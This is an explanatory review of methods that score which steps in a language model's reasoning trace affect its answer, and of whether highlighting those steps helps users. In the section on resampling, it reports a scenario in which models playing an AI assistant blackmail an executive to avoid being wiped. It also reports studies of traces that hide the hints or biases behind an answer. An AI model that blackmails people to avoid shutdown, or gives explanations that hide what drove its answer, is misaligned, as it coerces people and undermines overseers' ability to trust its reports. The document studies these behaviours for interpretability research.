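# Finding the Critical Steps in a Language Model's Reasoning, and Whether Highlighting Them Helps Users

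## Reasoning steps and the senses in which one can be critical

A chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the text that a large language model writes between a question and its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A model typically writes that it needs the third side, that 25 + 144 = 169, that the third side is therefore 13 cm, and that the three sides add up to 30 cm.

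Anyone can read that in a few seconds, but on harder problems a trace can run to hundreds of steps, and few users will read them all. Some researchers have therefore built ways to score how much each step matters to the answer. Others highlight parts of the text and test whether people then understand the answer better or catch more mistakes. "Critical step" has different meanings across this research, and treating them as one causes much confusion.

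### How a model comes to write a trace

Users first got language models to write out chains of thought by including worked examples or a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" in the prompt. Reasoning models do this without such prompts because their training rewarded long reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes one training method, which starts with an ordinary language model and a template that asks for reasoning inside one pair of tags and an answer inside another. The model produces 16 outputs for each question. A program compares each final answer with the known solution, or runs the code against tests, and also checks that the tags are in place. Training then makes outputs that score above the average for their question more likely. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also wrote longer outputs and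 rechecked its work more often, and at one stage the word "wait" suddenly became much more common.

That reward doesn't depend on whether the steps are correct, so a trace with a false line in the middle earns as much as a clean one if the final answer is right. The developers trained for readability later and separately, which is part of the reason a trace reads like an explanation. The first model mixed English and Chinese within a single trace, so for the released version they added examples of conversational reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

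### Where one step ends

Researchers have not agreed on a unit for a step. *TRACES* (2026), a paper on stopping a model's reasoning early to save computation, lists four ways to divide reasoning into steps: by token or sentence, at paragraph breaks, at points that the model marks or where its uncertainty shifts, and by asking a model to divide the text. Researchers usually split at double line breaks, since reasoning models tend to put them between thoughts. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) acknowledges that hardly anyone has tested this practice directly. The main evidence for it is a large human-annotated dataset in which paragraph breaks often fell where one subgoal ended and the next began.

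*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) notes that splitting reasoning at double line breaks can divide a piece of code, a derivation or a list of cases, and works poorly for a model that uses single breaks. It splits at a double break only where the text before it ends a sentence. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) splits reasoning into sentences instead, because one paragraph can contain several reasoning steps.

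The number of steps in a trace depends on the problem as well as the unit. With steps split at paragraph breaks, one 14-billion-parameter model in *TRACES* averaged 14 steps on grade-school word problems and 469 on AIME problems. The traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences. A claim that a small percentage of steps matters therefore means little without knowing how the researchers divided the text into steps.

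### Rollouts and answer distributions

A language model usually picks each next token (a word or piece of a word) at random, according to computed probabilities, so the same opening can lead to different endings. Researchers cut a trace off at some point, let the model finish it many times, and record its answers. Each completion is a rollout, and the share of rollouts that end in each possible answer is the answer distribution at that point. The difference between the distributions before and after a step estimates the step's effect on the answer. Bogdan and colleagues ran 100 rollouts per sentence, while Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, ran 50 per step.

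One number for that difference is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence). Write P(a) for the share of rollouts ending in answer a without the step, and Q(a) for the share with it:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) ln [P(a) / Q(a)], summed over all answers a.

Suppose the rollouts split evenly between two answers without the step and 80/20 with it. Then D = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ −0.235 + 0.458, or about 0.22 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If the step doesn't change the distribution, D is zero. Bogdan and colleagues put the distribution without the step first, and the order matters because swapping P and Q would give 0.19 nats.

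KL divergence measures how much a step shifts the model's answers but not in which direction, so a step that moved the split to 20/80 would also score 0.22 nats. Du and colleagues prefer the advantage, the change in the probability of one chosen outcome, which is +0.30 for the first answer in the 80/20 case. Bogdan and colleagues keep KL divergence but compare a step only with replacements that differ from it in meaning, a measure called counterfactual importance.

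### Four things "critical" can mean

The triangle will do again, with some room for trouble. Suppose someone asks what it would cost to fence a right-angled flower bed with sides of 5 m and 12 m, and the model writes this invented trace:

1. The 5 m and 12 m sides meet at the right angle.
2. Their squares add up to 25 + 144 = 159.
3. The third side is √169 = 13 m.
4. The perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 m.
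5. Fencing costs about $4 a metre.
6. The total is 30 × 4 = $120.

The question leaves open whether 12 m is the longest side. If it is, the third side is about 10.9 m and the bill is about $112. If half the rollouts from the question alone reach that answer, and all the rollouts that continue from step 1 reach $120, then step 1 changed the model's answer and no other step did.

Almost every step is critical in the sense that the argument logically needs it. For example, the total can't be calculated without the perimeter or the price. The exception is step 2 as written, because step 3 uses the correct sum, 169. Yet steps 3 to 6 don't change the answer distribution, since the model reaches $120 from any of those points. Du and colleagues make the same observation about a true-or-false logical expression. A strong model may reach the right value from anywhere in its trace, so a step that evaluates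 one part of the expression has an advantage of zero, even though a different value there might have made the result wrong. They regard the zero as correct because the model would have produced the information in that step anyway.

The error is in step 2 but does no harm here. Barez and colleagues describe the same pattern as silent error correction, in which a model miscalculates a hypotenuse as 16 but later uses 13 without comment. Other errors are fatal. In an olympiad problem that Wang and colleagues examined, the third step of a trace was a false claim that all roots of a certain polynomial, apart from 1, have absolute value below 1. The claim fails in the simplest case, where the polynomial factors as (r − 1)(r + 2) and has a root at −2, and the rest of the derivation depended on it. Their system, a panel of models that look for defects, therefore rates each defect's severity from neutral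 to fatal.

The steps worth checking depend on the reader. The person with the flower bed should check the $4 price, which came from the model's training data and can be compared with any shop's price list. Step 1 is also worth checking if they can see the bed. Rollouts would not flag the price if the model gives the same outdated figure every time, because the answer distribution would not change at that step, however wrong the figure is.

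The wording of a step also doesn't reliably indicate its effect. In a long geometry trace, Du and colleagues found two similar-looking self-checks. One raised the possibility of an error in the problem setup, and the chance that the model would reach its eventual answer did not change. The other questioned the coordinates of point A and exposed a wrong sign, and the chance rose from about 52% to about 94%.

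### Understanding an answer and judging it

A highlight can help a developer tracing odd behaviour understand how the model reached its answer, or help the gardener about to order fencing judge whether the answer is right. Highlighting step 1 shows the developer where the model settled on $120 rather than $112, but doesn't help the gardener notice an old price. Highlighting the price does help the gardener, but would mislead the developer about what decided between the two totals.

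Barez and colleagues describe how a model might reach a correct diagnosis by copying from similar cases in its training data, then justify it with textbook knowledge. The justification is a false account of how the model reached the diagnosis, but a doctor can still use it to check whether the diagnosis is correct. Barez and colleagues also warn that such text may invite too much trust and hide systematic errors. This seems right, because confirming one diagnosis doesn't show the doctor how the model will perform on a patient unlike those in its training data.

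Du and colleagues define a step's advantage relative to either the correct answer or the answer the model originally gave, and mostly use the original answer. When a trace ends in a wrong answer, the two choices can give a step opposite scores, because the step that led the model into its mistake raises the chance of the original answer and lowers the chance of the correct one. Anyone who uses these scores to highlight steps has to choose between the two outcomes.

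An explanation of a fault may also be more useful than its location for judging and repairing answers. Wang and colleagues had a model retry the competition problems from 877 traces in which their panel had flagged a defect. The model got 71.2% right when given only the positions of the defective steps, and 76.2% when also given a description of each defect and its severity. Because a model did the repairs, the result is at most suggestive about people.

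### Whether the trace reports what produced the answer

Highlights meant for understanding depend on the trace being faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer. The classic evidence that traces can be unfaithful comes from hint tests. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues rearranged multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed this pattern even when it led to wrong answers, with accuracy falling by as much as 36%, and never mentioned the pattern in their explanations.

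Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in 2025. They asked each question with and without a planted hint, such as a remark that an expert favours a certain option. When the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the trace acknowledged it. It did so about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Those two figures are widely cited, but they are less reliable than they look. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 openly available models and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly double the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader standard for what counts as acknowledgement. The rate also depends on how the traces are classified. Across all the models, one method gave 69.7% and another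 82.6%. No single rate should therefore be treated as a property of a model. Even at 74.8%, DeepSeek-R1 failed to mention the hint in about a quarter of the cases where it had changed the answer.

Unfaithfulness also occurs without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether place A is south of place B and whether B is south of A. Some models argued plausibly for "no" both times, changing the facts or the line of argument to support that answer. The rate was about 13% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. These rates are far below the omission rates in the hint tests, but the criteria were deliberately strict and catch only one kind of unfaithfulness. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a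 trace can be useful for assessing an answer without being a complete account of how the model reached it.

Drawing on findings like these, Barez and colleagues argue more generally that a chain of thought, without further verification, does not explain a model's answer. Their more fundamental reason is that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, computes along many paths at once, and a single line of prose can describe at most one of them. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, researchers who traced its internal activity found that it combined something like a lookup table with addition, but the model described using the schoolbook method of carrying digits.

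In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replied to an earlier version of that paper. They argued that a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because any short text has to leave things out. In one test, they sampled many traces for the same question. When the hint was attributed to a Stanford professor, one small model had close to a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while other small models stayed below 50%. Extra attempts barely raised the chance of a mention when the hint was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares. These figures should be treated with caution because the automatic judge used to detect mentions had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%.

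For stronger evidence, they took a trace that the model had written under the professor hint, but that never mentioned the hint, and attached it to the original question with the hint removed. The probability of the hinted answer still rose in all three small models they tested, though results for larger models were more mixed. The trace therefore carried part of the hint's influence to the answer and wasn't just added after the fact. Barez and colleagues now grant that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but still regard any notable amount as dangerous. Highlighting could have marked the text that influenced the answer in this experiment, but a person who read every marked word would still not have learned about the professor.

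## Resampling experiments that replace a step

Even an unfaithful trace affects the answer, because a model's earlier text is part of the input for every new word. Researchers can therefore test a step by having the model write something else in its place and seeing whether the answers change. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) did this with single tokens, swapping in the most likely alternatives at each position and sampling completions to find "forking tokens", whose replacement leads to a very different outcome. Bogdan and colleagues replaced whole sentences instead, which leaves far fewer places to test, since their average trace had 144 sentences but 4,208 tokens.

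### Forced answers

An older and cheaper method is to stop the model partway and demand an answer. Bogdan and colleagues tried this first. They cut each trace after every sentence, added the opening words of a final answer, and collected 100 answers at each cut. If F(i) is the distribution of answers after sentence i, then

forced-answer importance of sentence i = D( F(i−1) ‖ F(i) ).

The flower bed example shows the weakness of this score. With full rollouts, step 1 had all the influence. But a model forced to answer right after step 1 hasn't yet written down a perimeter or a price, so it will probably guess. Its guesses will settle on $120 only as those numbers appear in steps 4 to 6. Measuring influence with forced answers would therefore assign it to the arithmetic, even though the model was always going to do that arithmetic.

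The same thing happens whenever a model reliably writes a necessary sentence late in a trace. Forced answers before that sentence are mostly wrong, so they can't show which earlier sentences made the model likely to write it.

### Rollouts with and without the step

Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model finish. For a sentence S, they compare 100 rollouts that keep S with 100 that start just before it, where the model writes a new sentence T and continues from there. Everything before S stays the same. Call the answers with S in place A, and the answers without it A′. Then

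resampling importance = D( p(A′) ‖ p(A) ).

The trouble is that T is often just S in other words, and a paraphrase reveals little about whether S mattered. So they count only the replacements that differ in meaning, written T ≉ S:

counterfactual importance = D( p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) ).

Suppose there are two possible answers and 80% of rollouts with the step end in the first. Of 100 replacements, 60 are paraphrases, and 80% of their rollouts also end in the first answer. The other 40 differ in meaning, and only 30% of theirs do. Without the filter, the first answer's share is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60, and the score is

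0.60 ln(0.60/0.80) + 0.40 ln(0.40/0.20) ≈ −0.173 + 0.277 ≈ 0.10 nats.

With the filter, the share is 0.30, and the score is

0.30 ln(0.30/0.80) + 0.70 ln(0.70/0.20) ≈ −0.294 + 0.877 ≈ 0.58 nats.

The unfiltered score depends both on how much a step's content matters and on how likely the model was to write that content anyway. If 95 of the 100 replacements had been paraphrases, the unfiltered score would have dropped to about 0.002 nats, while the filtered score would have stayed at 0.58. When paraphrases lead to the same answers as the original step, the unfiltered score can only understate the step's importance, although Bogdan and colleagues suggest that it may overstate the importance of steps that the model keeps rewriting in similar words.

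These experiments need an automatic way to tell a paraphrase from a different sentence. An embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of two lists measures how closely they point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. Bogdan and colleagues count a replacement as different if its similarity to the original is below 0.8. They chose 0.8 because it was the median similarity between original sentences and their replacements, so about half of all replacements necessarily count as different.

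### Planning and backtracking outrank computation

The main experiments used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. Bogdan and colleagues ran it ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition-style questions, and picked ten that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. Resampling can only reveal a step's effect if the model's answers vary. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, 20 in all, and ignored sentences after the point where more than 98% of rollouts gave the same answer.

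GPT-4o then sorted the sentences into eight categories. The examples below come from a trace about how many binary digits (bits) the hexadecimal number 66666 has.

| Category | What the sentence does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Problem setup | Restates the problem | The task is to count the bits in 66666 |
| Plan generation | Decides what to do next | Convert the number to decimal |
| Fact retrieval | Recalls a fact or formula | Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four bits |
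| Active computation | Calculates | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| Uncertainty management | Expresses doubt or backtracks | Is that always the case? |
| Result consolidation | Gathers up results | So the number is 419,430 in decimal |
| Self-checking | Verifies earlier work | Go over the calculations again |
| Final answer emission | States the answer | The answer is 19 |

Active computation was the largest category, with 32.7% of sentences. Another 20.1% recalled facts, 15.5% made plans, and 14.0% expressed doubt or backtracked.

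Computation ranked as the most important when measured by forced answers, but planning and uncertainty management had higher counterfactual importance on average than computation and fact retrieval. Bogdan and colleagues found the same pattern in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, though on the same ten questions.

The reversal makes sense because the model can redo a missing calculation only in a full rollout. A forced answer has to rely on the reasoning already written, so it changes when a calculation adds a number. In a full rollout, the model usually redoes the calculation once it has chosen a plan, but it is less certain to choose the same plan. When Bogdan and colleagues resampled computation sentences, the model usually wrote another computation, often much the same one. When they resampled planning sentences, it more often wrote a sentence of another kind.

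Self-checking sentences, however, had lower counterfactual importance and tended to come in the second half of a trace. Final answer statements had the lowest importance of all. These are category averages, so they don't show whether any particular plan or doubt mattered.

### The hexadecimal trace

The bits problem shows how the method works on a single trace. The model first reasons that 66666 has five hexadecimal digits of four bits each, which gives 20 bits. But the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count, so the right answer is 19.

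The share of rollouts reaching 19 fell steadily over sentences 6 to 12, as the model reasoned toward an answer of 20. The share rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model proposed converting the number to decimal and working out the bits from there. This sentence had the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. The conversion gave 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹ and so needs 19 bits. The model flagged the conflict with its earlier answer of 20, redid the arithmetic and got the same result, but didn't suggest leading zeros as the reason until sentence 66. According to Bogdan and colleagues, forced answers miss the importance of sentence 13 entirely, because at that point the model has only proposed the conversion.

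The decline continued after sentence 12, where the model rightly considered that a leading zero might affect the count. A person looking for the turning point might well have chosen that sentence. Bogdan and colleagues also list five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13. One started with the first digit and correctly gave it as 0110, but that rollout still ended in a wrong answer. Two proposed converting the number, either to decimal or step by step, and both led to the right answer.

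The same paper also scored sentences by measuring attention inside the model, and those scores helped map how the later parts of this trace depended on one another.

### Effects on later steps

Rollouts can also show how one step affects another. Bogdan and colleagues calculate how often a later sentence, or one with a similar meaning, appears when S is in place, then subtract how often it appears when the model has replaced S with something different. A positive result means S makes the later sentence more likely.

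For example, in one trace the model had to work out how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. Its plan to count the 4s in the units place raised by 0.39 the probability of the sentence that starts the count. After calculating a difference of 89, the model remarked that this seemed large, and the remark raised the probability of five later doubts and checks by 0.25 to 0.32.

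Despite all that checking, the trace ended in a wrong answer. The model had counted 48 fours in the units place when there are 49, so the difference should have been 90. A step can lead to much more reasoning without improving the answer, and a reader who saw that step highlighted might trust the answer more because of the checks that followed.

### When the removed idea comes back

Replacing a sentence doesn't stop the model from generating the same idea later. If sentence 13 of the hexadecimal trace had been about something else, the model might still have introduced the conversion to decimal at sentence 16. Sentence 13's counterfactual importance would then be low, even if every correct answer depended on that conversion.

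Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, address this by removing the idea repeatedly. They resample from the chosen sentence and search the new text for the closest match to it. If the match is similar enough, they resample again from there, and they continue until the idea stays away or they reach a maximum number of rounds. The number of rounds that the idea survives is its resilience. They then calculate a stricter score from the rollouts in which the idea never returns:

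counterfactual++ importance = D( p(A′ | no sentence from S onwards resembles S) ‖ p(A) ).

They tested it on a blackmail scenario that Lynch and colleagues designed. A model playing an AI assistant called Alex reads a company's emails at 4:53 pm and learns that Kyle, the chief technology officer, will wipe Alex at 5 pm. Other emails reveal that Kyle is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose him, and their traces often include remarks about the need to survive.

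Macar and colleagues took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four models and ran 100 rollouts per sentence. The ordinary counterfactual scores were fairly even across types of sentence. On the stricter score, sentences that planned the blackmail scored higher than statements about self-preservation, which scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. If there were two equally likely outcomes and the score used natural logarithms, that would be a shift of two to four percentage points. Self-preservation statements were also the easiest to remove, disappearing after roughly one to four rounds.

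The low score seems to mean that the model's stated motive did little to cause the blackmail, and Macar and colleagues suggest that such statements serve more as after-the-fact justification. The labelling strengthens this evidence because it counted plans that stressed survival as self-preservation, which should have raised the score. But removing a sentence about survival doesn't remove the motive from the prompt, which tells the model to consider what its situation means for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and note that a model's internal processing may not match its text.

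The high score for planning also needs careful interpretation. A plan to threaten Kyle is almost the same event as the threat, so a rollout in which no such plan ever appears is unlikely to end in blackmail. Because counterfactual++ importance selects rollouts by what happens later, it can reflect the model's eventual decision as well as the effect of the original sentence. This selection addresses the objection about returning ideas, but the comparison no longer isolates the effect of changing one step.

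### Replacements the model would write itself

In all these experiments the model writes its own replacements. Earlier researchers often inserted text by hand, and Macar and colleagues tested whether the difference matters. They inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail or whistleblowing, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. The sentences were handwritten, came from other models, or came from the same model in a different context. For comparison, they resampled at the same point and kept the sentences that had the intended meaning.

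The borrowed and handwritten sentences had effects clustered near zero. The resampled ones had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated the behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, the model disregarded 24.5% of handwritten insertions but only 11.4% of resampled ones. Macar and colleagues think that out-of-place text triggers error correction, so the model ignores or overwrites it.

The results were less clear in mathematics, where the model ignored 32.3% of resampled sentences and only 9.2% of handwritten ones. Yet resampled sentences had a slightly higher average effect on a five-point scale (3.84 against 3.49). Handwritten edits therefore seem a poor test of reasoning about what to do, but the evidence against them is weaker for mathematics.

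### Influence without a single critical step

Sometimes no step stands out because the influence is spread across the trace. Like Zaman and Srivastava, Macar and colleagues took traces generated with a hint and moved them to questions without it, but they added each trace one sentence at a time. They used 40 multiple-choice questions on which a professor's supposed opinion made R1-Distill-Qwen-14B at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose a wrong answer. For each question, they found a trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They attached its first sentence to the unhinted question, then its first two, and so on, sampling 100 rollouts each time.

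The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to backtrack. Across the full set of traces, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when there was a hint. Macar and colleagues call this gradual influence "nudged reasoning". Highlighting the highest-scoring sentence in such a trace would suggest a turning point that didn't exist.

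In their study of job applications, Macar and colleagues instead looked for patterns across many traces. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job, based on résumés that were identical except for names suggesting different genders and ethnicities. For eight résumés, the researchers generated 500 traces per version and ran one rollout from each sentence. They grouped similar sentences and measured how much each group changed the rate of "yes" answers.

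A reminder in the reasoning that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the model's "yes" rate by as much as 7.5 percentage points. A statement that the candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered it by 5.9 points on one résumé. Macar and colleagues report that calling a candidate overqualified strongly encouraged a "no". Yet in their detailed results, "So maybe he's overqualified" slightly raised the "yes" rate on four résumés, by 1.0 to 1.3 points, while "So maybe he's too senior" lowered it by 2.7 points on another.

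The sentences the model wrote also differed between a Black woman's application and a white man's. On average, these differences accounted for 77.5% of the effect of ethnicity and gender on its decisions, although the statistical test was significant for only five of the eight résumés. The model almost never mentioned either characteristic as a reason.

### Cost, thresholds and noise

Scoring one average trace from the maths experiments takes about 14,400 rollouts, at 100 rollouts per sentence. Macar and colleagues consider resampling better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring, and the delay would also be a problem for a user waiting for a highlighted answer. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also criticises the amount of computation the method needs, and adds that resampling is less local than masking because the model rewrites everything after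 the replaced step.

The amount of computation resampling takes helps explain why the evidence is narrow. The ranking of sentence types comes from two fairly small models on ten maths problems, chosen because the models answered them inconsistently. The blackmail results come from one scenario. This evidence doesn't show that planning sentences would also rank highest in a medical answer or a legal summary.

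The similarity threshold is another weak point. Embeddings measure how similar sentences are, but similar sentences can still differ in the one detail that matters. In the flower-bed trace, "The third side is 13 m" and "The third side is 10.9 m" differ by one number. If the program treats them as paraphrases, it discards the replacement that would have changed the bill. Macar and colleagues used a different embedding model with its own median as the cutoff, so their scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

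Scores also become unreliable when nearly every replacement is a paraphrase. Bogdan and colleagues warn about sentences with fewer than about ten different replacements, and Du and colleagues make the same criticism. Suppose 80% of rollouts end in the first answer regardless of what the step says. With only five different replacements, all five will end in that answer about a third of the time, and the step will then score 0.22 nats despite having no effect. This noise tends to inflate scores, and it should affect computation sentences most because they have few different replacements, so it is unlikely to explain why planning sentences scored higher.

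Du and colleagues also point out that KL divergence counts shifts between answers that don't matter. More rollouts would not fix this. Suppose half the rollouts give the correct answer with or without a step, but the step changes the shares of two wrong answers from 40% and 10% of rollouts to 10% and 40%. The step scores about 0.42 nats even though the probability of the correct answer hasn't changed. That is higher than the score in many cases where a step makes the correct answer much more likely.

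## Experiments that track the chance of the final answer step by step

To avoid counting shifts between wrong answers, Du and colleagues plot the probability of a single outcome, such as the model reaching the correct answer, from the start of a trace to the end. A step matters if the probability jumps when the model writes that step.

### Value, Q-value and advantage

The curve has a standard description in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards. A finished trace gets a reward of 1 if it has the chosen outcome and 0 if it doesn't. Write s for the question plus all the steps so far, and a for the next step. Then

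V(s) = P(reward = 1 | s)

Q(s, a) = P(reward = 1 | s followed by a)

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The value V is the chance of the outcome before the model writes the step, and the Q-value Q is the chance afterwards. The advantage A is the change, Q − V. In the geometry trace with two similar self-checks, the one that exposed the wrong sign had an advantage of 0.42, and the other had zero.

Du and colleagues use the term "self-advantage" when the chosen outcome is the model's original answer, and "correctness-based advantage" when it is the correct answer. In the flower-bed trace, step 1 raised the chance of $120 from 0.5 to 1, so its self-advantage is +0.5. If the correct bill is $112, the same step has a correctness-based advantage of −0.5.

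The chance after one step is also the chance before the next, so the advantages in a trace add up to the total change in the chance. For self-advantage, the final chance is always 1 because the trace ends in its own answer, so the self-advantages sum to 1 − V(question). If the answer was 90% likely at the start, they sum to only 0.1, and the increases can total more than that only if the chance also drops along the way. Even if the chance starts at zero and never drops, at most nine steps can have advantages above 0.1, however long the trace is.

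### Why a single comparison is too noisy

If the true chance is p, an estimate from n rollouts has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). For p = 0.5 and the 50 rollouts that Du and colleagues use, this is about 0.07. An advantage is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is √(0.07² + 0.07²), or about 0.10. A step with no effect would then appear to shift the chance by 0.1 or more about a third of the time.

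The jump of 0.42 in the geometry trace is large enough to stand out anyway. Du and colleagues calculate that comparing two neighbouring points with 50 rollouts each reliably detects only differences of about 0.28 or more. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 392 rollouts per point.

Longer traces produce more false positives. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level would flag about 15 steps in a 300-step trace where the chance of the final answer never changed. Correcting for the number of tests reduces these false positives, but makes each test so strict that it misses most real jumps. In simulations, a corrected step-by-step test found at most 5% of jumps of 0.2 in that chance.

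### Finding jumps by pooling neighbouring steps

Pooling rollouts from many steps reduces the error. If the chance stays near 0.5 for 25 steps and then near 0.6 for the next 25, each stretch contains 1,250 rollouts. The standard error of the difference falls to about 0.02, so a jump of 0.1 is easy to see.

Changepoint detection finds such stretches automatically. Du and colleagues use an algorithm called PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), which divides the curve into flat segments that fit the data closely, with a penalty for each boundary between segments. Without the penalty, it would put a boundary at every small fluctuation. They set the penalty so that the algorithm would place any boundaries in at most 2% of simulated traces with no real change.

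A step at a boundary counts as consequential if there is at least a 95% probability that its advantage is larger than 0.1 in either direction, and if the boundary is clear enough to attribute to that one step. PELT found 17,310 boundaries in the self-advantage curves. Of these, 10,061 passed the size test, and 7,563 also passed the location test. About a quarter of the sufficiently large jumps received no label because they could have belonged to any of several steps. The median jump among the labelled steps was about 0.31.

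To test whether their labels replicate, Du and colleagues selected steps with half of the rollouts and checked them with the other half. Between 97% and 99% of the consequential steps passed again, compared with 10% to 36% of the steps that a separate test at each point had flagged.

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* had already applied changepoint detection to answer distributions token by token. A follow-up, *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026), supports the assumption that the curves are mostly flat. With hundreds of rollouts per position, the curves became smooth except at a few sharp forks. Most of the variation seen with fewer rollouts shrank with the square root of the number of rollouts, as sampling noise should. An AI agent carried out the follow-up research under human direction, using two 8-billion-parameter models and short multiple-choice problems.

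The segments are mostly flat, but Du and colleagues found a significant trend within 11% to 15% of them, where chance alone would produce 5%. The main danger is that the method attributes a gradual rise to a single step. When they simulated a steady climb spread over ten steps, it labelled a step as consequential in 67% of cases. They estimate that 4% to 13% of the self-advantage curves contain such climbs, with the highest share in the longest traces. The method also detects only about half of jumps of 0.15, compared with 96% of jumps of 0.3. Its counts are better read as counts of large, abrupt changes than of everything that influenced the answer.

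Even with pooling, the method takes a lot of compute. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the number of tokens needed by multiplying the rollouts per point by the number of points and by half the length of the trace. At 50 rollouts for each of 300 steps, a 10,000-token trace would take about 75 million tokens. Bigelow and colleagues found that smoothing the curve between forks made 30 rollouts per sentence about as accurate as three times as many without smoothing. But at the largest forks, which are the most important ones to highlight, the smoothed estimates were slightly worse than the raw ones.

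### Few steps are consequential

Du and colleagues took 30 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks, ranging from grade-school word problems (GSM8K) to AIME. Three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, wrote ten traces for each problem. For most of the experiments, the researchers switched off the models' thinking mode, which makes them reason at much greater length before answering. For comparison, they also had the smallest model answer problems from GSM8K and two years of AIME with thinking on.

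About 2% of the smallest model's steps were consequential with thinking off, and about 0.5% with thinking on. The lower percentage doesn't necessarily mean fewer consequential steps per trace, because traces have hundreds of steps with thinking on and mostly dozens with it off. For example, two consequential steps would be 2% of a 100-step trace and 0.5% of a 400-step one.

AIME traces almost always contained at least one consequential step, while traces from two easier benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH500 (a set of 500 competition-style problems), often had none. This is largely because there is little for a step to change when the model nearly always gives the same answer. A highlighter based on self-advantage would therefore leave many answers to easy problems unmarked.

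The types of step that mattered only partly match those Bogdan and colleagues identified by replacing sentences. Expressions of doubt and backtracking ranked high in both studies. Self-checking scored low in Bogdan and colleagues' study but was among the most often consequential types in correct traces with thinking off. With thinking on, calculation and doubt ranked highest. In incorrect traces, the step that stated the final answer was most often consequential. Du and colleagues take this to suggest that the model often invented a wrong answer at the end instead of building towards it. The disagreement between the studies is unsurprising because they used different models and measures, but it counts against any general rule about which kinds of sentence to highlight.

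### Traces that start out likely to succeed

The whole curve can also show how a model reaches its answer. Du and colleagues call a point "high" if they can be confident that the chance of the chosen outcome is above one half, which requires at least 32 of 50 rollouts to end in that outcome. They then sort every trace into one of six patterns.

| Pattern | Course of the curve |
|---|---|
| High throughout | High at every step |
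| Gradual climb | Starts below high and ends high, with no single step supplying half the climb |
| Sudden climb | Starts below high and ends high, with one step supplying at least half the climb |
| Dip and recover | Starts and ends high, but falls below in between |
| Reached high but ends low | High at some point, but not at the end |
| Never high | Not high at any step |

The share of traces in which the chance of a correct answer was high throughout rose from 24% to 61% when thinking was turned on, and from 25% to 39% when moving from the smallest model to the largest. In both comparisons, the increase came almost entirely from traces in which the chance would otherwise never have been high. Traces in which it started low and ended high contributed little.

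Du and colleagues conclude that more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins", which goes too far if it suggests that the model already knows the answer. Every rollout from the first step still includes a full round of reasoning, so a high starting value shows that the model can reliably reason its way to the answer. It may well fail if forced to answer at once. The 61% is probably also somewhat too high, because the researchers left out thinking traces with more than 600 steps, about a fifth of the total, and the longest traces tend to come from the hardest problems.

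Incorrect traces developed differently from correct ones. The chance of the eventual wrong answer was high throughout in only 1% to 3% of incorrect traces with thinking off, compared with 12.4% with thinking on. With thinking on, that chance climbed gradually in 59% of incorrect traces and suddenly in 24%. With thinking off, sudden climbs were somewhat more common than gradual ones. Someone looking for the single step where a long thinking trace went wrong will therefore often not find one.

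*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a more abrupt shift in reasoning, from exploring to converging. But it applies changepoint detection to the model's uncertainty about its predictions, and a model can suddenly become certain after drifting towards an answer for some time.

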